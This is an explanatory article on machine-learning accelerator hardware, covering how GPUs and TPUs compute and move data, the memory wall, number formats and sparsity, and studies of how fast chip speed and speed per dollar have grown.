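# Price-performance of machine-learning accelerators and the memory wall

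## How AI chips compute, store and move data, and how their progress is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. NVIDIA, the largest maker, sells graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) for the same work. Developers need accelerators to train AI models and then to run them for users (inference). How much training and inference they can afford depends on how quickly computing per dollar and per watt improves, and on whether memory can supply data fast enough for the arithmetic.

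Chip prices alone are a poor measure of the cost of computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that NVIDIA's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, a sixfold rise, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Memory has also improved, but the speed at which chips read data has usually grown more slowly than the speed at which they calculate. Engineers call the resulting limit on performance the memory wall.

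A handful of chips recur in the evidence:

| Chip | Maker | Year |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | NVIDIA | 2016 |
| V100 | NVIDIA | 2017 |
| A100 | NVIDIA | 2020 |
| H100 | NVIDIA | 2022 |
| B200, GB200 | NVIDIA | 2024 |
| B300, GB300 | NVIDIA | 2025 |
| Rubin | NVIDIA | 2026 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 2023 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | Google | 2024 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Google | 2025 |
| TPU 8t, 8i, 8tx, 8i Max | Google | 2026 |

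The year for each NVIDIA chip up to the B300 is when its generation was first released, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, the B200 to Blackwell and the B300 to Blackwell Ultra. A name that starts with GB denotes a module joining Blackwell GPUs to Grace, NVIDIA's general-purpose processor. Google's newest pair, the 8tx and 8i Max, dates from November 2026, when Vahdat announced it in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026).

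### One multiplication, from memory and back

A neural network is mostly large grids of numbers, or matrices, and running it means multiplying them. To compute each entry of the product, the chip multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the other and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), an arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns therefore takes about 2n³ FLOP, because the product has n² entries and each entry needs n multiplications and about n additions.

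The matrices start out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how Google's TPU multiplies them. The TPU copies a chunk of each matrix from HBM into a small memory on the processor itself. From there it loads a block of 8 × 128 numbers and a block of 128 × 128 numbers into the matrix unit, a grid of cells that each multiply and add. The larger block stays in the cells while the smaller one moves through them. Each cell multiplies its two numbers, adds the running sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down. The TPU then copies finished chunks of the result back to HBM. It copies the next chunk of input while the grid works on the current one, so the arithmetic stalls only when copying takes longer than calculating.

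Data takes a similar route through an NVIDIA GPU, but the parts are smaller and more numerous. The processor consists of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors, 132 of them in an H100 and 148 in a B200, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*. Each block contains tensor cores, which only multiply matrices, and slower units for general arithmetic. The first tensor cores, in the V100, handled 4 × 4 matrices and completed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA gives each streaming multiprocessor 256 kilobytes of memory just for intermediate results, so they don't have to be written to HBM and read back. Programmers have to manage all this data movement, and MLC's programming guide, *GPU Execution Model*, lists moving data efficiently between the chip's memories among the core tasks of writing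 fast code.

On-chip memory is fast but small. On a TPU, it feeds the matrix unit about 22 times faster than HBM can. But the TPU 8t has only 128 megabytes of it, compared with 216 gigabytes of HBM (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*), so a large model has to be stored in HBM and moved to the processor in pieces.

This arrangement works for matrix multiplication because, for n × n matrices, the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n². Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an H100, with two bytes per number, requires 1.1 trillion FLOP, which the tensor cores finish in 1.1 milliseconds at their peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second. The two inputs and the result occupy 0.4 billion bytes, which take 0.12 milliseconds to move between HBM and the processor if each byte moves only once. If one of the matrices is instead multiplied by a single column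 of numbers, the arithmetic takes only 0.14 microseconds, but reading the matrix still takes 40 microseconds, so the tensor cores sit idle more than 99% of the time. Whether a program runs into the memory wall depends on its arithmetic intensity, the FLOP it performs for each byte it moves.

### Capacity, bandwidth and links

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* describes three hardware limits on any computation: how fast the chip calculates, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can hold. Memory capacity is how many bytes the attached memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from or write to it. Capacity and bandwidth can increase independently. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading its whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. A B300 has more than twice the bandwidth, at 8 terabytes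 per second, but reading its whole memory takes 36 milliseconds because it holds 288 gigabytes.

Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) fills two terabytes at two bytes each, so storing the parameters alone takes seven B300s. The chips must exchange partial results over links that are slower than HBM. NVIDIA's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second on an H100, about a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth, and the standard connection to the host computer carries 128 gigabytes per second. On a TPU v5p, the link along each direction of the network is about 25 times slower than HBM.

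The two makers also connect their chips differently. NVIDIA links GPUs through switches, so data can travel between any two chips in a group in one hop. A current rack holds 72 GPUs. Google has mostly linked each TPU only to its four or six nearest neighbours. This is cheaper and extends to thousands of chips, but data for a distant chip must pass through many others. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a new layout for the TPU 8i, a chip designed for inference, that cuts the longest path among 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven.

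Link bandwidth figures are comparable only if they count traffic the same way. NVIDIA quotes 1.8 terabytes per second for Blackwell Ultra, counting both directions. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis lists 900 gigabytes per second for the same link on its specification page *NVIDIA B300*, counting one direction.

### Number formats

A number's format sets how many bits (zeros or ones) represent it. FP32 uses 32 bits, or four bytes; FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Most specification sheets also list variants such as BF16, TF32 and INT8. BF16 uses 16 bits and covers as wide a range as FP32, but with fewer significant digits. TF32 is NVIDIA's lower-precision version of FP32 for tensor cores, and INT8 holds whole numbers. More bits give more precision but need more storage and computing, as Epoch AI notes in the documentation of its hardware database. AI developers have moved towards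 fewer bits as new chips supported them. NVIDIA added FP16 hardware with the P100, FP8 with the H100 and FP4 with the B200.

A circuit that multiplies numbers with fewer bits takes up less of the chip, so designers can fit more of these circuits in the same area. Each number also occupies fewer bytes, so the same bandwidth delivers more numbers per second and the same memory holds a larger model. The H100's peak speed doubles from about 495 trillion FLOP per second in TF32 to 990 trillion in FP16, and doubles again to 1,980 trillion in FP8.

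Designers usually double a chip's throughput when they halve the number of bits, but the ratio is a design choice and some chips depart from it. The TPU v4 runs INT8 no faster than BF16. SemiAnalysis lists the B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and three times as many, 13,500 trillion, in FP4. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives 4,000 trillion in FP16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8, more than four times as many. At higher precision, FP64, which scientific simulations use, often runs at a sixteenth of the FP32 rate or less, because AI work has little need for it.

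Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so FP4 requires scale factors to be accurate enough. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, splits a matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block, plus a single 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. Each number therefore takes up 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits, which is why NVIDIA claims a memory saving of about 1.8 times over FP8 rather than 2 times. In a post promoting the chip, the company says the loss of accuracy compared with FP8 is often less than about 1%.

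Comparing chips in different number formats can make one look far better than it is. NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra is 7.5 times as fast as the H100, based on 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 for Blackwell Ultra and 2,000 trillion in FP8 for the H100. With both chips in FP8, the gain is 2.5 times. The larger figure is a fair measure only for developers whose models work well in four bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, for mixing formats from FP16 down to FP4. The growth it implies is nearly double what they find.

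### Dense and sparse figures

Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to process a matrix up to twice as fast by skipping zeros, provided at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. NVIDIA's sparse speed figures count the skipped operations as though the chip had performed them, while dense figures measure speed without this shortcut. Developers have to prune a model to fit the pattern, so the dense figure is the safer guide to ordinary work.

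Specification sheets often lead with the sparse figure. NVIDIA (2024) lists 4,000 trillion FLOP per second for FP8 on its H100 datasheet, with a footnote that reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity". Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* repeats the warning for users of a university cluster.

Halving the headline speed gives the dense speed for the H100, but not for every later chip. In FP4, Blackwell Ultra reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second dense and 20,000 trillion sparse, so its sparse speed is only 1.33 times its dense speed. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion for "inference" and 35,000 trillion for "training", and says only in footnotes that the first number is sparse and the second dense. Halving the inference figure would understate Rubin's dense speed by almost 30%.

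### Speed, price and power

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip would perform per second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock tick. It can be calculated from the chip's design. For example, a TPU v5p has eight matrix units of 128 × 128 cells, and each cell performs two operations per tick, for a total of 262,144 operations per tick. At about 1.75 billion ticks per second, the peak is 459 trillion FLOP/s, the figure Google quotes. NVIDIA calculates its peaks using the chip's boost clock, the highest speed it runs at.

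Real programs run below a chip's peak speed, and the share of the peak they reach is called utilisation. Software accounts for much of the gap. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* describes several versions of the same FP32 matrix multiplication, all written for one GPU. The simplest ran at 309 billion FLOP/s, 1.3% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. Having neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory addresses raised that to 8.5%, and working on tiles held close to the arithmetic units raised it past 68%. The last version reached 93.7%. Most of the overall gain came from moving data less often.

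Some operations cannot approach a chip's peak speed however well the programmer writes the code, because tensor cores only multiply matrices. A model also has to add, normalise and take exponentials, and these operations run on slower general units. The lecture slides *Scaling on GPUs* put tensor cores at hundreds of trillions of FLOP/s and the general units at tens of trillions. On an H100, dense FP16 throughput on the tensor cores is about 15 times FP32 throughput on the general units.

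Price-performance is peak FLOP/s divided by the purchase price in dollars. An H100 at $34,000 has a price-performance of 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar in dense FP16. The measure excludes the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes beside its chart. That chart uses 32-bit speeds, although modern training mostly runs in formats with fewer bits. Some researchers adjust prices for inflation and others, including Del Sozzo and colleagues, do not, which matters over a decade or more.

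Energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as FLOP per joule. At 990 trillion FLOP/s and 700 watts, the H100 performs 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule.

The wattage in that sum is rated power, usually the thermal design power (TDP), which is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. It is only a rough guide to how much power a chip draws. For the B300, Del Sozzo and colleagues use 1,100 watts and SemiAnalysis uses 1,200, while NVIDIA allows Blackwell Ultra up to 1,400. These figures differ partly because the product comes in different versions. A chip can also exceed its rating for short periods, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is often about two-thirds of peak draw. SemiAnalysis also gives an "all-in" figure of 1.9 kilowatts per B300, which lowers the chip's calculated efficiency by more than a third.

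None of these measures includes memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and links as well as their FLOP/s. Peak FLOP/s remains the common measure because makers have published it for nearly every chip since the 2000s.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers report progress either as growth per year or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, after T years it has multiplied by (1+g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

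doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1+g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Here g is 0.49, and 0.693 / 0.399 gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Ten years at that rate would multiply performance per dollar by 54. At 30% a year the multiple would be 14, so a modest disagreement between two estimates becomes a large one when somebody extends them.

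A yearly growth rate can also be calculated from two data points. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, this is a yearly factor of 37^(1/9), or about 1.49, which is again 49% growth a year. The match is partly luck, since one figure compares two chips and the other averages over all the chips buyers purchased. An estimate from two chips also depends heavily on the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead fit a curve through many chips, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year and β is the continuous growth rate. The yearly growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

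A ratio's annual growth factor is the growth factor of its numerator divided by that of its denominator. If arithmetic speed grows by 50% a year and memory bandwidth by 25%, the number of FLOP a chip can perform per byte it reads grows by a factor of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, or 20% a year, and doubles every 3.8 years. A program that did just enough arithmetic per byte to keep the first chip's tensor cores busy would have to do about twice as much to keep them busy on a chip made four years later.

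## What chip specifications show about speed and launch price

Datasheets are the longest record of progress in AI chips. Based on the speeds they list and on launch prices, the peak FP16 speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled about every 1.4 years since 2007, while their launch price has doubled about every five years.

### From datasheets to a doubling time

Researchers choose chips to compare and record each one's release date, peak speed and launch price. They plot the natural logarithm of speed against time. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line on such a plot, so they fit a line by least squares and calculate the growth rate from its slope. For FP16 speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 62.3% a year, which corresponds to a slope of 0.484 and a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.484 = 1.43 years.

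Speeds are fairly easy to find. Del Sozzo and colleagues took them from NVIDIA's own documents where they could, and otherwise from two online hardware databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz. NVIDIA publishes less detail than it used to, so for the B200 and B300 they calculated the speeds from the specifications of the multi-GPU platforms that contain those chips.

Launch prices are much harder to find than specifications. Large customers negotiate in private, and NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its best datacenter chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion" than a published number, and they found one for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Epoch AI fills such gaps in its hardware database from news coverage and archives of old prices. A trend in launch prices can therefore leave out both bulk discounts and the premiums buyers pay in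 a shortage.

### Three studies

Before 2022, estimates of how long GPU speed per dollar took to double ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), of Epoch AI, tried to narrow the range by merging two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years overall. It doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train milestone AI models, but the overall figure is well within the interval for this small group, 1.54 to 3.13 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the faster rate arose because AI labs had started buying better GPUs, and they chose about 2.5 years as the doubling time for the technology itself.

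A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, concentrated on 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that AI researchers commonly use, including Google's TPUs, and compared them with 1,948 GPUs of all kinds. In the AI sample, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and FP32 speed per dollar every 2.1 years. Google rented out its TPUs rather than selling them, so the study estimated their prices from Google Cloud's rental price, assuming that 40% of it was profit. Only 33 chips had usable prices, so the interval for speed per dollar is wide.

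Del Sozzo and colleagues, who first posted their paper in January 2026, cover only NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs but track them from 2007 to 2025.

| Study | Chips | Speed doubles every | Speed per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32: 2.31 years (2.14–2.51) | FP32: 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) |
| Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos | 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32: 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | FP32: 2.1 years (1.6–2.9) |
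| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16: 1.43 years; FP32: 1.67 years | FP16: 2.03 years; FP32: 2.55 years |

The brackets show 95% intervals in the first row and 90% intervals in the second. Intervals for the third row can be estimated from the fit statistics that Del Sozzo and colleagues tabulate. Release date accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of FP16 speed, but only 54% for the logarithm of price. The standard formula then gives 90% intervals of about 1.36 to 1.51 years for the doubling time of FP16 speed and 4.2 to 6.2 years for that of price.

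These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every chip as independent evidence and many chips are near-copies. Del Sozzo and colleagues list six versions of the K40, an older GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat two of them, the K40c and K40d, as a single chip.

Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year in the Del Sozzo data. Dividing the annual growth factor for FP16 speed by the one for price gives 1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41, or 41% more speed per dollar each year. A direct fit to speed per dollar gives a slightly different figure, 40.8%, because it includes only the 68 GPUs with a known price. At these rates, chips would be 127 times as fast and four times as expensive after ten years, with 32 times the speed per dollar.

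Achieved speed follows the same trend as peak speed only if chips keep reaching the same share of their peak. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos put that share at anywhere from 20% to 70% in AI training, depending on the model and how developers divide it among chips. All three studies also count each chip once, however many the maker sold. The Del Sozzo fit gives the L2, which NVIDIA designed mainly for export under US restrictions, the same weight as the H100, which accounted for most spending on AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI weights chips by sales to get its figure of 49% a year since 2023.

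### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree most about speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed grew 51% a year for FP32 and 62% for FP16, and they compare these figures with Epoch AI's 28% and 36%. The 36% comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024).

Most of the gap comes from tensor cores. Epoch AI treats them separately from the chip's general arithmetic units, and the 2023 study gives no growth rate for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever unit is fastest and put both kinds in the same series, because they argue that the two compete for space on the chip. Their FP16 series starts with FP32 speeds, because NVIDIA had no FP16 hardware before 2016, and switches to tensor cores in 2017. Their FP32 series switches in 2020, when tensor cores began to support TF32. TF32 keeps only 19 bits of each number,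 so the "FP32" series does not measure speed at the same precision throughout.

Switching from general-unit FP32 to tensor-core FP16 makes the H100 15 times faster. Spread over the 18 years of data, that gain is equivalent to about 16% a year (15^(1/18) = 1.16). Without it, growth is about 40% a year, close to Epoch AI's 36%.

The combined series is closer to what developers gained, because tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a similar figure for growth in machine-learning performance per chip, about 1.6 times a year since 2015. But the combined series includes the effect of a one-time change in chip design in its annual growth rate, so extending the trend is risky.

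The studies agree much more closely on speed per dollar. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years in the first study, 2.1 in the second and 2.55 in the third, although only the third counts tensor cores. The speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs grew faster than that of other chips, but their prices also rose. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their price trend with the one found by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, whose sample includes laptop and desktop GPUs and leaves out tensor cores. In that sample, speed rose by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%.

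Number formats can also change which chip is the better buy. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming GPU, had the best FP32 speed per dollar of any chip in their data. In INT4, a four-bit integer format, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon.

Looking only at NVIDIA leaves out some fast-improving competitors. In 2017 NVIDIA's best datacenter GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. By 2025 AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's. AMD's best FP16 speed therefore grew about 24% a year relative to NVIDIA's. Much of this was catching up, as AMD added its own version of tensor cores only in 2020.

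Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, compared with the 30% that Epoch AI reports for leading AI chips. They use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, while Epoch AI adjusts its prices. Adjusting the Del Sozzo prices would widen the gap, because it would make older chips look more expensive and progress look faster. In Epoch AI's sales data, the adjustment raises growth from 45% to 49% a year.

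There is more than one reasonable way to adjust prices for inflation. Our World in Data uses consumer prices, which show what else the buyer could have bought with the money. Epoch AI uses a price index for the data industry in one of its charts. That chart also sets the price of each GPU at one-eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, so that the price includes a share of the networking and other hardware.

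Del Sozzo and colleagues also fit trends to the fastest GPU of each year. Its FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year and its price by 22.7%, both faster than for all GPUs, so developers who always bought the fastest chip paid a growing premium for the extra speed. Speed per dollar for these chips grew by about 37% a year (1.687 / 1.227 = 1.37), slightly less than the 41% for all GPUs.

### Huang's law

NVIDIA's own account of its progress is far more dramatic. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Merritt's NVIDIA blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* coined the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column made it popular.

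Huang's law has no fixed definition. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu take Huang's original wording to be a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. In the newspaper column that The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes, performance more than doubles every two years. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, which means doubling every 0.8 years, or 138% growth a year.

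Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the 2024 version rests on only five GPUs or chip generations. It also mixes number formats, starting with the P100 at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and ending with the B200 at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. Removing sparsity halves the B200 figure, and moving from FP4 to FP16 divides it by roughly four, leaving 2,500 trillion, or 132 times the speed of the P100. Growth then falls from 138% a year to about 84%, which still includes the gain from tensor cores, which the P100 did not have.

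The thousandfold gain is real for a developer who used FP16 in 2016 and whose models now work well in FP4 with sparsity. Extrapolating it would be a mistake, because it came partly from cutting the bits per number from 16 on the P100 to 4 on the B200, and another fourfold cut over the next eight years would leave only one bit.

### Where the speed came from

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, offered a breakdown of the gains in a keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). It covers the decade from the K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion:

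| Source | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | From 32 bits to 16 and then 8 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | One instruction starts many multiplications |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | From 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes |
| Sparsity | 2× | Tensor cores skip some zeros |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. Using fewer bits helps so much because a multiplier's area shrinks faster than the bit width of the numbers it handles. In figures Dally presents for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres, a 16-bit one 1,640 and an 8-bit integer one 282.

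Tensor cores save energy by using complex instructions. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. In Dally's example, this overhead takes 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as the FP16 multiply-and-add that follows. A tensor-core instruction multiplies small matrices, so the same overhead covers many more operations and comes to only 22% of the energy for the arithmetic. Because a chip's power is limited, the energy it saves on instructions can go into more arithmetic.

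Manufacturing seems to play a surprisingly small part, but Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* found nearly the opposite. In its data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all progress.

The two accounts measure speed differently. Dally's chart begins with 32-bit arithmetic and ends with sparse 8-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. On an H100, Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos put 8-bit tensor-core speed at about 30 times FP32 speed on the general units, and sparsity doubles that to 60. Dividing the chart's gain by 60 leaves about 17 times over the decade, close to the 20 times that follows from FP32 speed doubling every 2.3 years.

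The increase in transistors per chip can account for most of that slower growth. In the same study, the number doubled every 2.9 years, an elevenfold increase in a decade, while clock speeds did not change significantly. Designers also need transistors to build tensor cores, so how much of the growth is due to manufacturing and how much to design depends partly on how one counts.

Designers made room for AI on chips partly by cutting hardware for other uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that FP64 speed peaked with the H100 and has fallen since, because NVIDIA has used the transistors for number formats that AI developers want. The B300 has very few FP64 units.

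NVIDIA has also used more silicon per chip. Chip makers print the circuit through a mask, and the largest area they can print at once, called the reticle limit, is 858 square millimetres. Dies grew slowly until they reached this limit. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so NVIDIA builds in spare units. The full H100 design has 18,432 general FP32 units, but the products on sale have at most 16,896 switched on.

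*Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) describes how designers now join several dies in one package to get past the reticle limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the B200's two large processor dies as one GPU. Part of the recent growth in speed per chip therefore comes from an increase in the size of what NVIDIA calls a chip.

### Which gains can continue

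Number formats, the largest factor in Dally's list, have the least room left to improve. Epoch AI sees "little or no room" to go below the 4 to 8 bits that are now common. A two-bit number can take only four values. To make better use of the available bits, Dally suggests storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and choosing the range of each format more carefully. These ideas could make four-bit arithmetic more accurate and efficient, but they are unlikely to produce another 16-fold gain.

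NVIDIA can also give more of the chip to formats with fewer bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because they expect both to keep pace with FP16, but they note an exception in the B300, which runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8. FP4 speed has therefore recently grown faster than the FP16 trend suggests, but designers can reassign the same space only once.

Complex instructions can save little more energy. If overhead is only 22% of the energy spent on arithmetic, removing it would let a chip do at most 1.22 times as much work for the same energy. Sparsity could still help. Dally thinks chips could skip more than half of the numbers in a matrix. But developers would have to prune their models further without losing accuracy.

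Transistors are still shrinking. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) traces GPUs from 28-nanometre manufacturing in 2012 to 3-nanometre in 2025, with 2-nanometre already available. *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, assuming transistors cannot get much smaller than a single silicon atom. The forecast leaves out new kinds of transistor and chip design, so it is better read as a limit on shrinking than on AI chips as a whole.

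People in the field disagree about what happens next. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will continue at the same rates, because using fewer bits and adding dies are short-term solutions. According to Merritt, Dally expects Huang's law to hold even as the gains from Moore's law diminish. In a more recent talk, reported in the NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series*, Dally again saw diminishing returns from smaller transistors and expected more of the gains to come from chip design.

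Adding dies can keep raising the speed of each package, but it does less for speed per dollar, because every die costs money to make. NVIDIA lists Rubin, its 2026 chip, at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, about four times the H100's 990 trillion in 2022, which is growth of 42% a year. But Rubin has two large processor dies and the H100 has one, so speed per die only doubled, growing by about 19% a year.

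## What buyers paid: sales, rental and production-cost records

Epoch AI bases its sales-weighted growth rate of 49% a year in performance per dollar on quarterly sales estimates and purchase prices from 2023 to 2025 for 24 accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. In the first quarter of 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second. In the last quarter of 2025, it bought 1.4 trillion, after adjusting for inflation. The 49% rate is the trend fitted to all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

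### An average weighted by spending

Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats by counting bit-operations, which are a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's FP16 and FP8 speeds both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second, because halving the bits doesn't raise a chip's bit-operations per second if its speed only doubles.

For each quarter, Epoch AI then calculates

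performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i stands for each chip in turn. The top line is all the performance sold that quarter, and the bottom line is all the money spent on it. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. The GB300 took 53% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so its performance per dollar makes up more than half of that quarter's average.

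Until mid-2024 performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year, because most spending went to the H100 and its sister chip, the H200, and buyers had little better to switch to. The two chips accounted for 70% of spending by the second quarter of 2024. After Blackwell arrived, its share of spending rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later, and over that period performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

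The growth rate also depends on how one measures it. The average dollar bought 2.5 times as much at the end of the series as at the start, or only 40% more each year over two and three-quarter years. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49% a year, because most of the growth came in the middle of the series. In the last quarter of 2025 the average rose only about 2.5% from the previous quarter, since Blackwell had already replaced most of the older chips. The 49% therefore averages one slow stretch and one change of generation, and a forecast for the next year or two should depend more on when Rubin reaches buyers and at what price.

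Prices are the weakest part of the data. Epoch AI estimates most of them from reported transactions, order values and statements by executives. It lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but gives every other chip a single price, so the series misses later price changes for those chips.

The table compares chips with an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
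|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | Sale price |
| H100/H200 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price |
| GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | Amazon's cost |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's cost |

The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. It offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but buyers in China spent about $4 billion on it in some quarters because they could not legally buy the H100.

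The GB300's advantage over the GB200 depends on using 4-bit numbers (FP4), as does its 200-fold gain over the P100. In FP8, it would have two-thirds as many bit-operations as in FP4, and about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar. A developer whose models need eight bits would have done slightly better with a GB200.

The figures for Google and Amazon are not comparable with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes NVIDIA's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which includes the partners' profit but none for Google or Amazon. If Google had sold the TPU v6e at a gross margin of 60%, meaning that 60% of the price was left after paying for the chip, it would have offered the same performance per dollar as the GB300.

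Google's cost for its TPUs is the right figure for measuring how much computing Google gets for its money, but an AI developer that rents them also pays Google's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and those sales should eventually show the chips' market price.

### What a B200 costs to make

NVIDIA's own production costs are much lower than its prices. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost down as follows:

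| Part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Losses from faulty packages | $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 |

The processor dies do all the arithmetic but account for less than 15% of the cost. Memory accounts for nearly half.

These are estimates, since neither NVIDIA nor its suppliers publish the prices. In its notes on the method, Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte for HBM, $17,000 for each silicon wafer, and that 40% to 70% of the processor dies on a wafer work. It estimates packaging costs from the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes and packages the chips. The least certain item is the loss from faulty packages. When a finished package fails its tests, TSMC cannot recover the dies and memory inside it, so the failures add to the cost of each working chip.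 If 65% to 95% of packages pass, the loss is between $420 and $1,700 per working chip.

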